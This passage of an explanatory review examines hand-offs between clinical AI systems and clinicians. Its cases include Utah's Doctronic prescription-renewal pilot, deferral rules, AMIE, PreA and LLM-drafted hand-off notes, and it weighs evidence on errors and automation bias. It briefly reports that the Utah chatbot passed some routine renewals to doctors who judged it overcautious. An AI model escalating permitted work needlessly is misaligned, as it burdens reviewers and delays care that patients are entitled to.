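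Doctors at work may also be less suggestible than doctors in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying an LLM's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from those of doctors who had not. This is only weak evidence against copying, because the notes would also look similar if the LLM mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway. Researchers would have to look at the cases where the LLM was wrong to learn whether doctors catch its errors.

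## Passing a case from AI to a clinician

In most of the systems described so far, a clinician works on the case and the AI comments on it. In some newer services, the AI first questions the patient or reads the image, then either finishes the task or passes it to a clinician. That clinician has not watched the case develop, so she depends on how the system chooses which cases to pass on and on the information it includes with them.

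### The steps of a hand-off

A prescription service in Utah illustrates the steps. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew about 190 medicines for $4 each through a chatbot made by the company Doctronic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The state waived some of its rules so the company could try this. The chatbot checks the old prescription and asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug.

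The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic's software to pass a case to a doctor if it falls outside treatment guidelines, if the patient may have a complication from the medicine, or if the information conflicts, as when a pharmacy database shows a newer dose than the label on the bottle. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who is told that the renewal came from an AI. These two routes are valuable because they work even when the software fails to detect its own mistake. But if the software can't verify the patient's identity or the label, the patient gets an email address for technical support instead of a doctor.

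The next step is choosing who receives the case. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains that in Utah, the case goes to a doctor who works for Doctronic's telehealth service. That doctor may be easier to reach than the one who first prescribed the medicine, but has probably never met the patient.

The system then has to give the doctor enough information to decide, in a form she will read. In *PCP-Bot*, Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that questions simulated patients before a visit. Clinicians rated its longer summaries as more useful, but found the output less relevant when the conversation had been long. These ratings don't show which summaries helped clinicians catch errors.

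A summary cannot include information the AI did not have. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no evidence in public documents that Doctronic's AI has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that the pilot excluded drugs requiring regular laboratory monitoring. Yet the pilot's list includes the thyroid hormone levothyroxine and a heart-failure drug, both of which need blood tests to be used safely. The chatbot asks patients whether they have had their tests, but they may not know which tests are due or what the results were. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether access to the patient's existing health record should be a condition of the pilot.

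Finally, the doctor has to acknowledge the case. Until she does, nobody is working on it. If she never answers, the outcome depends on the default. While doctors approve every renewal in advance, an unanswered request leaves the patient without the medicine. Once the AI can send renewals before a doctor reviews them, an unanswered query from a pharmacist could leave a wrong renewal in place. The safer default varies with the medicine and the patient. Missing a few days of blood-pressure tablets may be worse than an unreviewed renewal, but a blood thinner can be dangerous for someone who has developed a stomach ulcer, as the head of Utah's medical licensing board warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agreement's escalation protocols set no deadline for the doctor's reply and name no substitute, so a hospital copying the scheme would need to add both.

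### A confidence threshold

Deferral is an AI system's decision to leave a case to a human. The simplest method uses the model's score. In a hypothetical example, software scores 1,000 chest X-rays from 0 to 100, and 50 of the X-rays show tuberculosis. The software clears every X-ray that scores below a threshold and passes the rest to a radiologist, who detects 90% of the tuberculosis in the X-rays she reads.

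| Software clears scores below | Images the radiologist reads | Cases the software misses | Cases the radiologist misses | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (clears nothing) | 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 400 | 1 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 200 | 4 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 80 | 14 | 3.6 | 17.6 |

The first threshold saves 600 readings and misses about one extra case. Raising it from 5 to 20 saves another 200 readings and misses 2.7 more cases, or one for every 74 readings saved. Raising it from 20 to 50 misses one more case for every 13 readings saved. The hospital has to choose a threshold, and the choice depends on what the radiologist would do with the time saved.

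The table assumes that she is equally accurate whichever images she gets, which is doubtful. With a threshold of 5, tuberculosis appears in 12% of her images instead of 5%, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But reading only difficult images all day may tire her. A threshold also doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes, such as the one tuberculosis case that scored below 5 and so never reaches her.

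### A rule learned from past errors

A confidence threshold rests on the assumption that a clinician will do better than the model on cases where the model is unsure. She may not if, for example, the image is too blurred for either to read well. A hospital could test the assumption on, say, 1,000 old cases for which it knows the model's answer, the radiologist's answer and the correct answer.

| Model's confidence | Cases | Model wrong | Radiologist wrong |
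|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 6 | 18 |
| Medium | 250 | 30 | 10 |
| Low | 150 | 45 | 51 |

The model alone makes 81 errors and the radiologist alone makes 79. If the model defers to the radiologist only when its confidence is low, the pair makes 87 errors, more than either alone. If it also defers when its confidence is medium, errors fall to 67 and the radiologist reads 400 images. The best rule in this example is to defer only when confidence is medium, which results in 61 errors and requires the radiologist to read 250 images.

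CoDoC, a system from Google, learns a rule of this kind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues trained it on the diagnostic model's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct answer for each past case (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*). It works without the images and without retraining the diagnostic model. In data from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. These results come from replaying old cases, in what Google DeepMind (2023) called a hypothetical medical setting.

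A learned rule has its own problems in use. In the invented example, it leaves the model to decide 150 cases in which the model is wrong 30% of the time. Few hospitals would accept that, and a repeat image or another test would make more sense than relying on either the model or a radiologist. The rule is also fitted to one version of the model and one group of radiologists, so a software update or a change of staff can make it out of date. The past opinions used to learn the rule come from radiologists who read every case, but a radiologist who sees only deferred cases may take the hand-off itself as a hint that something is wrong.

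### Utah's results

Doctronic's triggers are written conditions rather than a numerical threshold, but they create the same trade-off between workload and errors. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months, when a doctor reviewed every case. Scaled to 100 requests, the results are as follows.

| | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
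|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6 (wanted more information, such as a blood test) |
| AI passed the case to a doctor (28) | 19 | 9 (thought the AI overcautious) |

If the AI had been working alone, doctors would not have had to handle 72 of every 100 requests, but about six of those 100 would have been renewed when a doctor wanted to hold them. Stricter triggers would catch some of those six but add to the nine unnecessary hand-offs. The state said it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution. That seems right for a trial, although doctors who find that nearly a third of the cases passed to them are routine may start to review hand-offs less carefully.

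These rates measure agreement, not accuracy. The doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily spot a question it should have asked. Fortune (2026) reported a higher figure, Doctronic's statement that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. But according to the company's proposal to the state, that figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals. In that study, treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnosis in 81%.

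The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents in about the first three months. Nonalgorithmic, citing local journalists, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Many of the others presumably ended before the AI reached a recommendation, since it had recommended renewal in 72% of the earlier cases. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state. They have flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI each time. The error rate can't be calculated without the number of renewals checked, but the flagged cases show that not all disagreements were about paperwork.

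In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) reports that by October, Utah had pilots with three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and that two health systems had signed on.

### Doctors signing off an AI's consultation

A renewal is a narrow decision. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, studied a much larger hand-off, in which an AI conducts the whole interview and a doctor makes the diagnosis official. Their system, guardrailed AMIE, was built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model. It works in four steps:

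1. The AI questions the patient by text, forms possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. It may not give the patient any diagnosis or treatment advice, and a second AI agent screens each reply for such advice.
2. It writes a clinical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A doctor opens a screen with the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit the note and the message.
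4. She either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no advice until she has chosen.

The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The AI's leading diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the early-career doctors and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups were working in an unfamiliar way, and the researchers say the study probably underestimates clinicians.

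Reviewing the AI's work took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough. Doctors asked for a follow-up in 6.7% of the AI's cases. If each follow-up took as long as a full consultation, the saving would fall to about 33%, and it would disappear if 40% of cases needed one.

Independent physicians judged that the doctors' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The doctors themselves thought that 40% of the sections needed edits that were probably clinically relevant. They also shortened the AI's notes, often by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, which the next clinician might have wanted to check.

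The reviewing doctors also stopped few errors, rejecting only four of the AI's messages. The leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 scenarios. The paper appears to have counted these after review, so the doctors must have approved at least seven messages with a wrong leading diagnosis. Some of these errors may have been harmless, because the right diagnosis was usually further down the list and the plan could include a test for it. Still, the independent physicians rated the final decision favourably in only half of the AI's cases.

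Each scenario came with ten warning signs that a good interview should cover. The AI covered 64% of them, more than either group of clinicians (40% and 52%), but its interviews still had gaps. A reviewer reading a fluent conversation has to notice which questions are missing. To ask one herself, she has to choose the follow-up, which takes a whole consultation. An option to send the patient one more question would make that check much quicker.

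The patients in this study were actors, and the doctors had no queue of other patients waiting. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) have since tested AMIE in a working primary-care clinic, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

### A report read in 15 seconds

Specialists in two hospitals in western China had far less time. Many patients there go to a hospital without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao and colleagues tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before the appointment and writes the specialist a report with up to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. They randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it. They analysed data from 2,069 patients, who saw 111 specialists.

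| Average minutes per patient | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patient uses the chatbot | 3.51 | 0 |
| Specialist reads the report | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 |

(The reading time of 0.25 minutes covers both PreA groups. Without PreA, the report contained only the patient's age and sex.)

Consultations in the trial were 29% shorter, with or without staff help. After allowing for reading time, each specialist saved a little over a minute per patient. Each patient spent three and a half minutes to make this possible. *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026) describes this as partly a shift of effort onto patients. Patients waited about half an hour to be seen anyway, so many may not have minded. Basu's more serious objection is that these consultations were already very short, and the trial did not measure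 whether the diagnoses were right or whether anyone came to harm.

The trial therefore provides little evidence of how specialists handled PreA's errors. The researchers compared its reports with the specialists' own notes and found disagreement in only 3% to 6% of cases, depending on the topic. But the notes were blank on that topic in over a quarter of cases, and agreement can mean either that PreA was right or that the specialist went along with it. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its suggested diagnoses as one of the most valuable features, so they were at least reading that part. Basu calls for a direct count of how often doctors adopt, change or reject the AI's diagnoses, and how often the AI leaves out something important.

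A quick look at an AI's report is much less risky before a consultation than in place of one. In fifteen seconds, a clinician can read perhaps 60 words but can't verify a medical history. The specialists did not need to verify it, because they were about to meet the patient and could ask again. The doctors who reviewed AMIE's cases had more time but only a transcript.

### Approving too quickly and repeating the work

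A hand-off can fail if the reviewer approves the AI's work without working through the case themselves. Hurried clinicians tend to choose the easiest response. Here that is approval, because disagreeing means contacting the patient, finding a test result or writing a new plan. Neither the Utah figures nor the AMIE study compares reviewers given different amounts of time, so neither shows how much worse this becomes under pressure.

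Officials can then overestimate the protection that review provides. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that members objected to renewals for patients nobody had seen. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. That argument holds only if the doctors had the time and information to find mistakes. The state could test this by adding some unsuitable renewals to the queue and counting how many the doctors stopped.

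The opposite failure is for the doctor to repeat all of the AI's work. If she reads the whole transcript, questions the patient again and writes her own note, the AI has saved no time, and the patient has told the same story twice. Repeating the work may be the right response to an AI that errs often, but then the hospital would do better without the AI.

Utah plans to reduce review in stages. Under the agreement, doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% each month, and the cases the AI passed to a clinician are analyzed quarterly. Fortune and Nonalgorithmic both report that the 250 applies separately to each group of medicines, which is much stricter. In July, according to AP, doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

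Checking a sample can reveal a faulty system but protects few individual patients. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and ten are dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 65%. The reviewer must then recognise the error, and the patient may already have been taking the medicine for weeks. Drawing more of the sample from risky drugs would help. So would giving the reviewer the patient's full record and having her judge the case before she sees the AI's decision, which repeats all the work but only for the sampled cases.

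## AI-written hand-off notes between clinicians

With three nursing shifts a day, a patient who stays in hospital for a week is handed from one nurse to another about 20 times. LLMs now draft some of the notes for these hand-offs. Unlike a doctor who receives a case from an AI, the clinician who signs such a note has usually looked after the patient, so she can correct the draft if she reads it carefully.

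### What a hand-off loses

A doctor finishing her shift knows things she never wrote down, for example that a patient looked worse this afternoon than his test results suggest. She has a few minutes per patient to mention what seems important, and the next doctor remembers part of it. Losing this information matters most at night. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that the night doctor covers more patients, has never met most of them and has less supervision from senior colleagues.

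Structured protocols reduce the loss by giving both clinicians the same list of things to cover. The best known is I-PASS, named for the initials of its five parts. The patient in this example is invented.

| Part | What the doctors say |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | She is stable but could get worse tonight. |
| Patient summary | She is 72 and came in two days ago with pneumonia. She is on antibiotics and two litres of oxygen, and takes a blood thinner. |
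| Action list | Check her potassium result at 10 pm. |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | If she needs more than four litres of oxygen, call intensive care. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor repeats the main points in her own words and asks questions. |

Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that their 2014 results showed 23% fewer medical errors and 30% fewer preventable adverse events (avoidable injuries from care). *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* gives starting rates per 100 admissions of 24 errors and four preventable adverse events, so I-PASS was associated with five or six fewer errors and about one fewer injury for that number of admissions.

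The study compared results before and after the change, and the hospitals introduced training and an electronic tool along with the five headings, so the improvement can't be attributed to the headings alone. Better hand-offs also don't always measurably improve outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that eight of nine elements of the hand-off were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly.

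Clinicians also tend to follow a protocol less closely over time. *Addition of CORES* cites a hospital where a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96%. An LLM could go further by filling in most of the headings.

### How an LLM drafts the note

Three hospitals in Taiwan have used LLM drafts for nursing hand-offs since October 2024. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, describe the steps:

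1. The nurse selects a patient, and the software fetches data from up to nine record systems. It takes only recent data, such as laboratory results from the past 48 hours and scan reports from the past 24.
2. It sends each type of data to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its own instructions, for example to mark abnormal results or summarise a scan report. The instructions forbid the LLM to add new values or draw inferences.
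3. The LLM also writes recommendations for nursing care, which nurses used to write themselves.
4. The software assembles the sections into one document. The nurse reads it, edits it and clicks "Confirm".

The LLM can invent things at the second step. During testing, it produced an average temperature that was not in the record. The developers tried stricter instructions but were still not confident enough in the LLM, so they stopped using it for vital signs and displayed the recorded figures directly. An invented reason is harder to spot than an invented number. One summary in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease, but the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose.

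A summary can omit information because the LLM never received it. The Taiwanese LLM, for example, is not given an abnormal blood test from 50 hours ago. An LLM can also leave out information it was given. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) describe a summary that left out the patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes mentioned it.

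A draft can also get every fact right and still mislead through its emphasis. If the 72-year-old's rising need for oxygen comes in the last line, below a paragraph about an old knee operation, a hurried night doctor may miss it. One physician in Kahl's study complained that a colonoscopy patient's summary included her bunions and chickenpox.

Finally, an LLM can copy mistakes. If somebody recorded the wrong allergy years ago, the LLM will probably repeat it, and the new wording may make the old error look like a recent finding. Clinicians copy mistakes too, and their own summaries also contain inaccuracies. In the comparison that included the diabetes patient, reviewers noticed 11 in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

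### An early test on emergency patients

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 1,600 patients admitted from a New York hospital's emergency department. Fixed rules copied test results, vital signs and medicines into each note, and Llama 2, a small open model, wrote the patient's story and the plan. Three emergency physicians each rated the LLM's note and the original doctor's note for the same 50 patients.

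| | LLM's notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a reference note (0 to 1) | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Consistency with the source notes (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Usefulness, rated by physicians (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Safety, rated by physicians (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Safety ratings of 2, a significant risk | 11 of 150 | 1 of 150 |

The LLM did better on the automatic scores in the first two rows, but the physicians preferred the doctors' notes. The first score counts word pairs shared with a reference note. The researchers had corrected the reference notes themselves and trained the LLM to imitate notes of the same kind, which gave the LLM an advantage. The second score is lower when a doctor adds something she knew but had not recorded elsewhere, even though such additions may be the most useful part of a hand-off.

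Most of the risk came from missing information and faulty logic. The physicians rated the danger from missing information at 2 in 13 of 150 ratings and the danger from faulty logic at 2 in 11, while they considered the few invented details almost harmless. They rated the notes as if nobody would edit them, so these figures describe a worst case. The same three physicians had helped to prepare the training notes, and Hartman is chief executive of a company that develops such software, according to Freeman.

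Later tests with stronger models than Llama 2 also found many omissions. Kahl's team collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries by GPT-4, and 46 comments mentioned missing information while five mentioned inventions or errors. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of 100 emergency visits in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. Kahl and colleagues report that 47% of those summaries left out relevant information. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) cites another study in which emergency clinicians found omissions and mischaracterisations in AI hand-off summaries.

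### Editing and reading in live use

The Taiwanese hospitals provide by far the most data on what clinicians do with drafts. From October to December 2024, nurses edited about 73% of roughly 327,000 drafts and confirmed the other 27% unchanged. Depending on the hospital, shift and month, the share they edited ranged from 51% to 86%. (One hospital's counts of edited drafts are identical in October and November for all three shifts, which suggests a copying error, but leaving that hospital out barely changes the total.)

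Like an override rate, an edit rate doesn't show whether the clinicians were right. A nurse who changes one word also counts the same as one who rewrites the page. Chen and colleagues did not classify the edits. At one hospital, nurses edited 80% to 86% of overnight drafts and 67% to 68% of daytime ones. The nurses may have had more time at night, or the overnight drafts may have been worse.

The time nurses took to complete each note fell from an average of 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, including the wait for the draft. The comparison is rough because the researchers had only one month of earlier data and the hospitals redesigned the form at the same time. In the paper, 1.0–2.2 minutes of the new total is the nurse's own time. But the LLM's time is 15% of the nurse's in every hospital, shift and month, so the researchers presumably calculated this split instead of measuring it.

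In two minutes, a clinician can read a one-page hand-off note but can't compare it with nine record systems. A nurse who has spent eight hours with the patient can check much of the note from memory, but may not know about a scan report that arrived an hour ago.

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a test of AI drafts for another kind of hand-off, the discharge summary that goes to a patient's outpatient doctors. Eleven doctors on a 24-bed unit received drafts by email every morning for ten weeks and used AI text for 57% of discharges. They thought it saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at best. The researchers suggest that checking a draft felt like less effort than writing one. It may also have been less effort because the doctors thought less about the patient, which the logs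 can't measure.

The doctors commented on 100 drafts and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and made-up information in two. They considered one draft likely to cause moderate harm. It included the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the nine-day course was complete and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The next doctor could have concluded that the patient still had an infection. Independent reviewers, however, saw no risk in this draft. Most of the comments came from doctors who had used the draft, so they may under-represent the worst drafts.

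At Children's Health in Dallas, an AI tool summarises surgeons' notes for the intensive-care nurses who take over after an operation. Hagland (2026), in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, reports that nurses evaluated 117 summaries and rated the AI's versions higher than the surgeons' on seven of nine qualities, including thoroughness and clarity, but not on accuracy or being up to date. The AI spelled out the surgeons' abbreviations, which made the summaries easier to understand but slower to read, and nurses sometimes paused to wonder whether the surgeon had meant what the AI wrote.

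### Errors that survive editing

Researchers need to examine a draft after editing to find out how well clinicians correct it. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) did this at NYU Langone Health in New York. Ten junior doctors read each patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each of two summaries of the hospital stay. An LLM had written one and the patient's own doctors the other, and the junior doctors did not know which was which.

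Editors changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the doctors' text, which the researchers took as a sign that the LLM's drafts were better. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and found the LLM's more complete. But they judged the LLM's version to contain more false or confused statements in 52 of 200 comparisons, and the doctors' version to contain more in 19. Most of the differences were slight, and many involved events in the wrong order.

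Some of the edits that the junior doctors didn't make were therefore probably needed corrections. Trust in AI can't explain this, because they did not know which text came from an LLM. The LLM's fluent style may have hidden the errors, or three minutes may have been too short to find them, but the study can't separate these explanations. The researchers also didn't count the errors in the drafts before editing, so the share that the junior doctors caught is unknown.

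Clinicians with more time did better in a small randomised trial in Kyoto. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had 17 doctors write discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented eye patients, either from scratch or by editing an LLM's draft. Specialists who did not know how each document had been written rated its overall quality from 0 to 10.

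| | Discharge summary | Referral letter |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's draft, unedited | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Doctor alone | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| LLM's draft, edited by a doctor | 7.8 | 8.0 |

Editing clearly improved the drafts, though in the main analysis only the edited referral letters were significantly better than the ones doctors wrote from scratch. The doctors had no three-minute limit, and those who wrote a summary from scratch took over seven minutes. Those given a draft took about a minute less, but that difference could be due to chance. Referral letters seemed to take longer with a draft. A hospital that introduces drafts mainly to save time may therefore lose the careful editing that made them good.

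None of these studies deliberately added errors to the drafts, so they don't show what share of invented or omitted details clinicians catch. Researchers have run that kind of test with mammogram grades and treatment advice.

### Omissions and links to the record

Suppose a draft contains 20 statements about a patient whose record contains 600. If each statement links to its source and takes five seconds to check, a doctor can check them all in under two minutes. To check that nothing important is missing, she would have to read the other 580 statements in the record, which would take about 48 minutes at the same pace. She may notice an invented statement because it looks odd, but nothing in the draft alerts her to a missing one. Accepting an incomplete draft is therefore an omission error of the kind that automation bias produces.

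A doctor who has treated a patient all week may notice when a draft leaves something out. But April Liang, one of the Stanford researchers, found the drafts especially helpful for patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before they went home, and these were the patients whose missing details she was least likely to notice. The drafts can also prevent omissions. One reminded her to tell a patient's outpatient doctors about anaemia.

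NYU now links every fact in its drafts to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, but it added the links after its study. All of Stanford's drafts had such links from the start, and doctors reported no errors in the drafts, according to epocrates. Neither hospital's results include a comparison of drafts with and without links, so they don't show whether links help clinicians catch errors.

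Links should make invented facts easier to catch if clinicians open them and read closely, but the dermatology physicians accepted wrong answers because the cited passages were on the right topic. Links can't reveal copied mistakes, because the source contains the same mistake, or omissions, because a missing fact has no link. Doctors still found omissions in a quarter of the Stanford drafts, often because something had happened after the LLM wrote the draft overnight, or because the information was in laboratory data and not in the notes.

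Software can check hand-off notes for some kinds of missing information. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes models that flag incomplete notes. One model caught about three-quarters of the cases where safety information was missing, but the test notes were artificial. A model that sees only the note also can't detect that a blood thinner has been left out of a list of the patient's other medicines. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* uses a panel of LLMs to check whether a summary contains the facts it should. This helps a hospital compare systems before buying one, but someone first has to decide which facts matter for each patient.

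### The receiver's read-back

An LLM can draft most of an I-PASS hand-off, but not the synthesis by the receiver. Other protocols include this step too. In *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy*, Smith, Buzalko and colleagues (2018) made "read-back" a named part of their protocol for moving patients from the emergency department to a ward.

When the night doctor repeats what she has understood about the 72-year-old, the day doctor may notice that she didn't mention the blood thinner. The read-back tests her understanding and also checks the note against the day doctor's memory, which includes things not in the record. It can therefore catch an omission that both doctors would overlook in a written draft.

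A polished draft could weaken the read-back. The doctors may skip the conversation because the note looks complete. If they do talk, the night doctor may read the draft aloud, which doesn't show that she has understood it. A day doctor who did not write the note may also have thought less about what the night doctor needs to know. However, drafts could also leave more time for conversation. Nurses in the Taiwanese hospitals used to spend about an hour per shift on hand-offs, including explaining each patient to the next nurse. They could use the time saved on typing to talk more, but Chen and colleagues measured only the time spent on the document. Hospitals could protect the read-back by asking the receiver to give it without looking at the draft.

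### Missing evidence on harm

None of these studies of LLM drafts measured whether patients came to more or less harm. Stanford's harm ratings were doctors' opinions of the harm an unedited draft might have caused. Duke University planned to evaluate its AI hand-over summaries with surveys of satisfaction and completeness, according to DIHI, its health innovation institute.

In a randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania (TrialX), some hospital doctors get a button that drafts the note for whoever takes over their patients. The main outcome is the time doctors spend writing. The registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2025) also lists burnout and the incoming doctors' ratings of the notes, but no count of medical errors or injuries.

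The I-PASS study did count preventable injuries, and researchers could do the same for LLM drafts. If four in 100 admissions involve a preventable injury, a trial would need about 5,300 admissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to three in 100, and somewhat more if it randomised wards instead of patients. The three Taiwanese hospitals treat about 22,000 inpatients a month, so finding enough patients would be easy. The main expense would be paying reviewers to look for injuries in the records.
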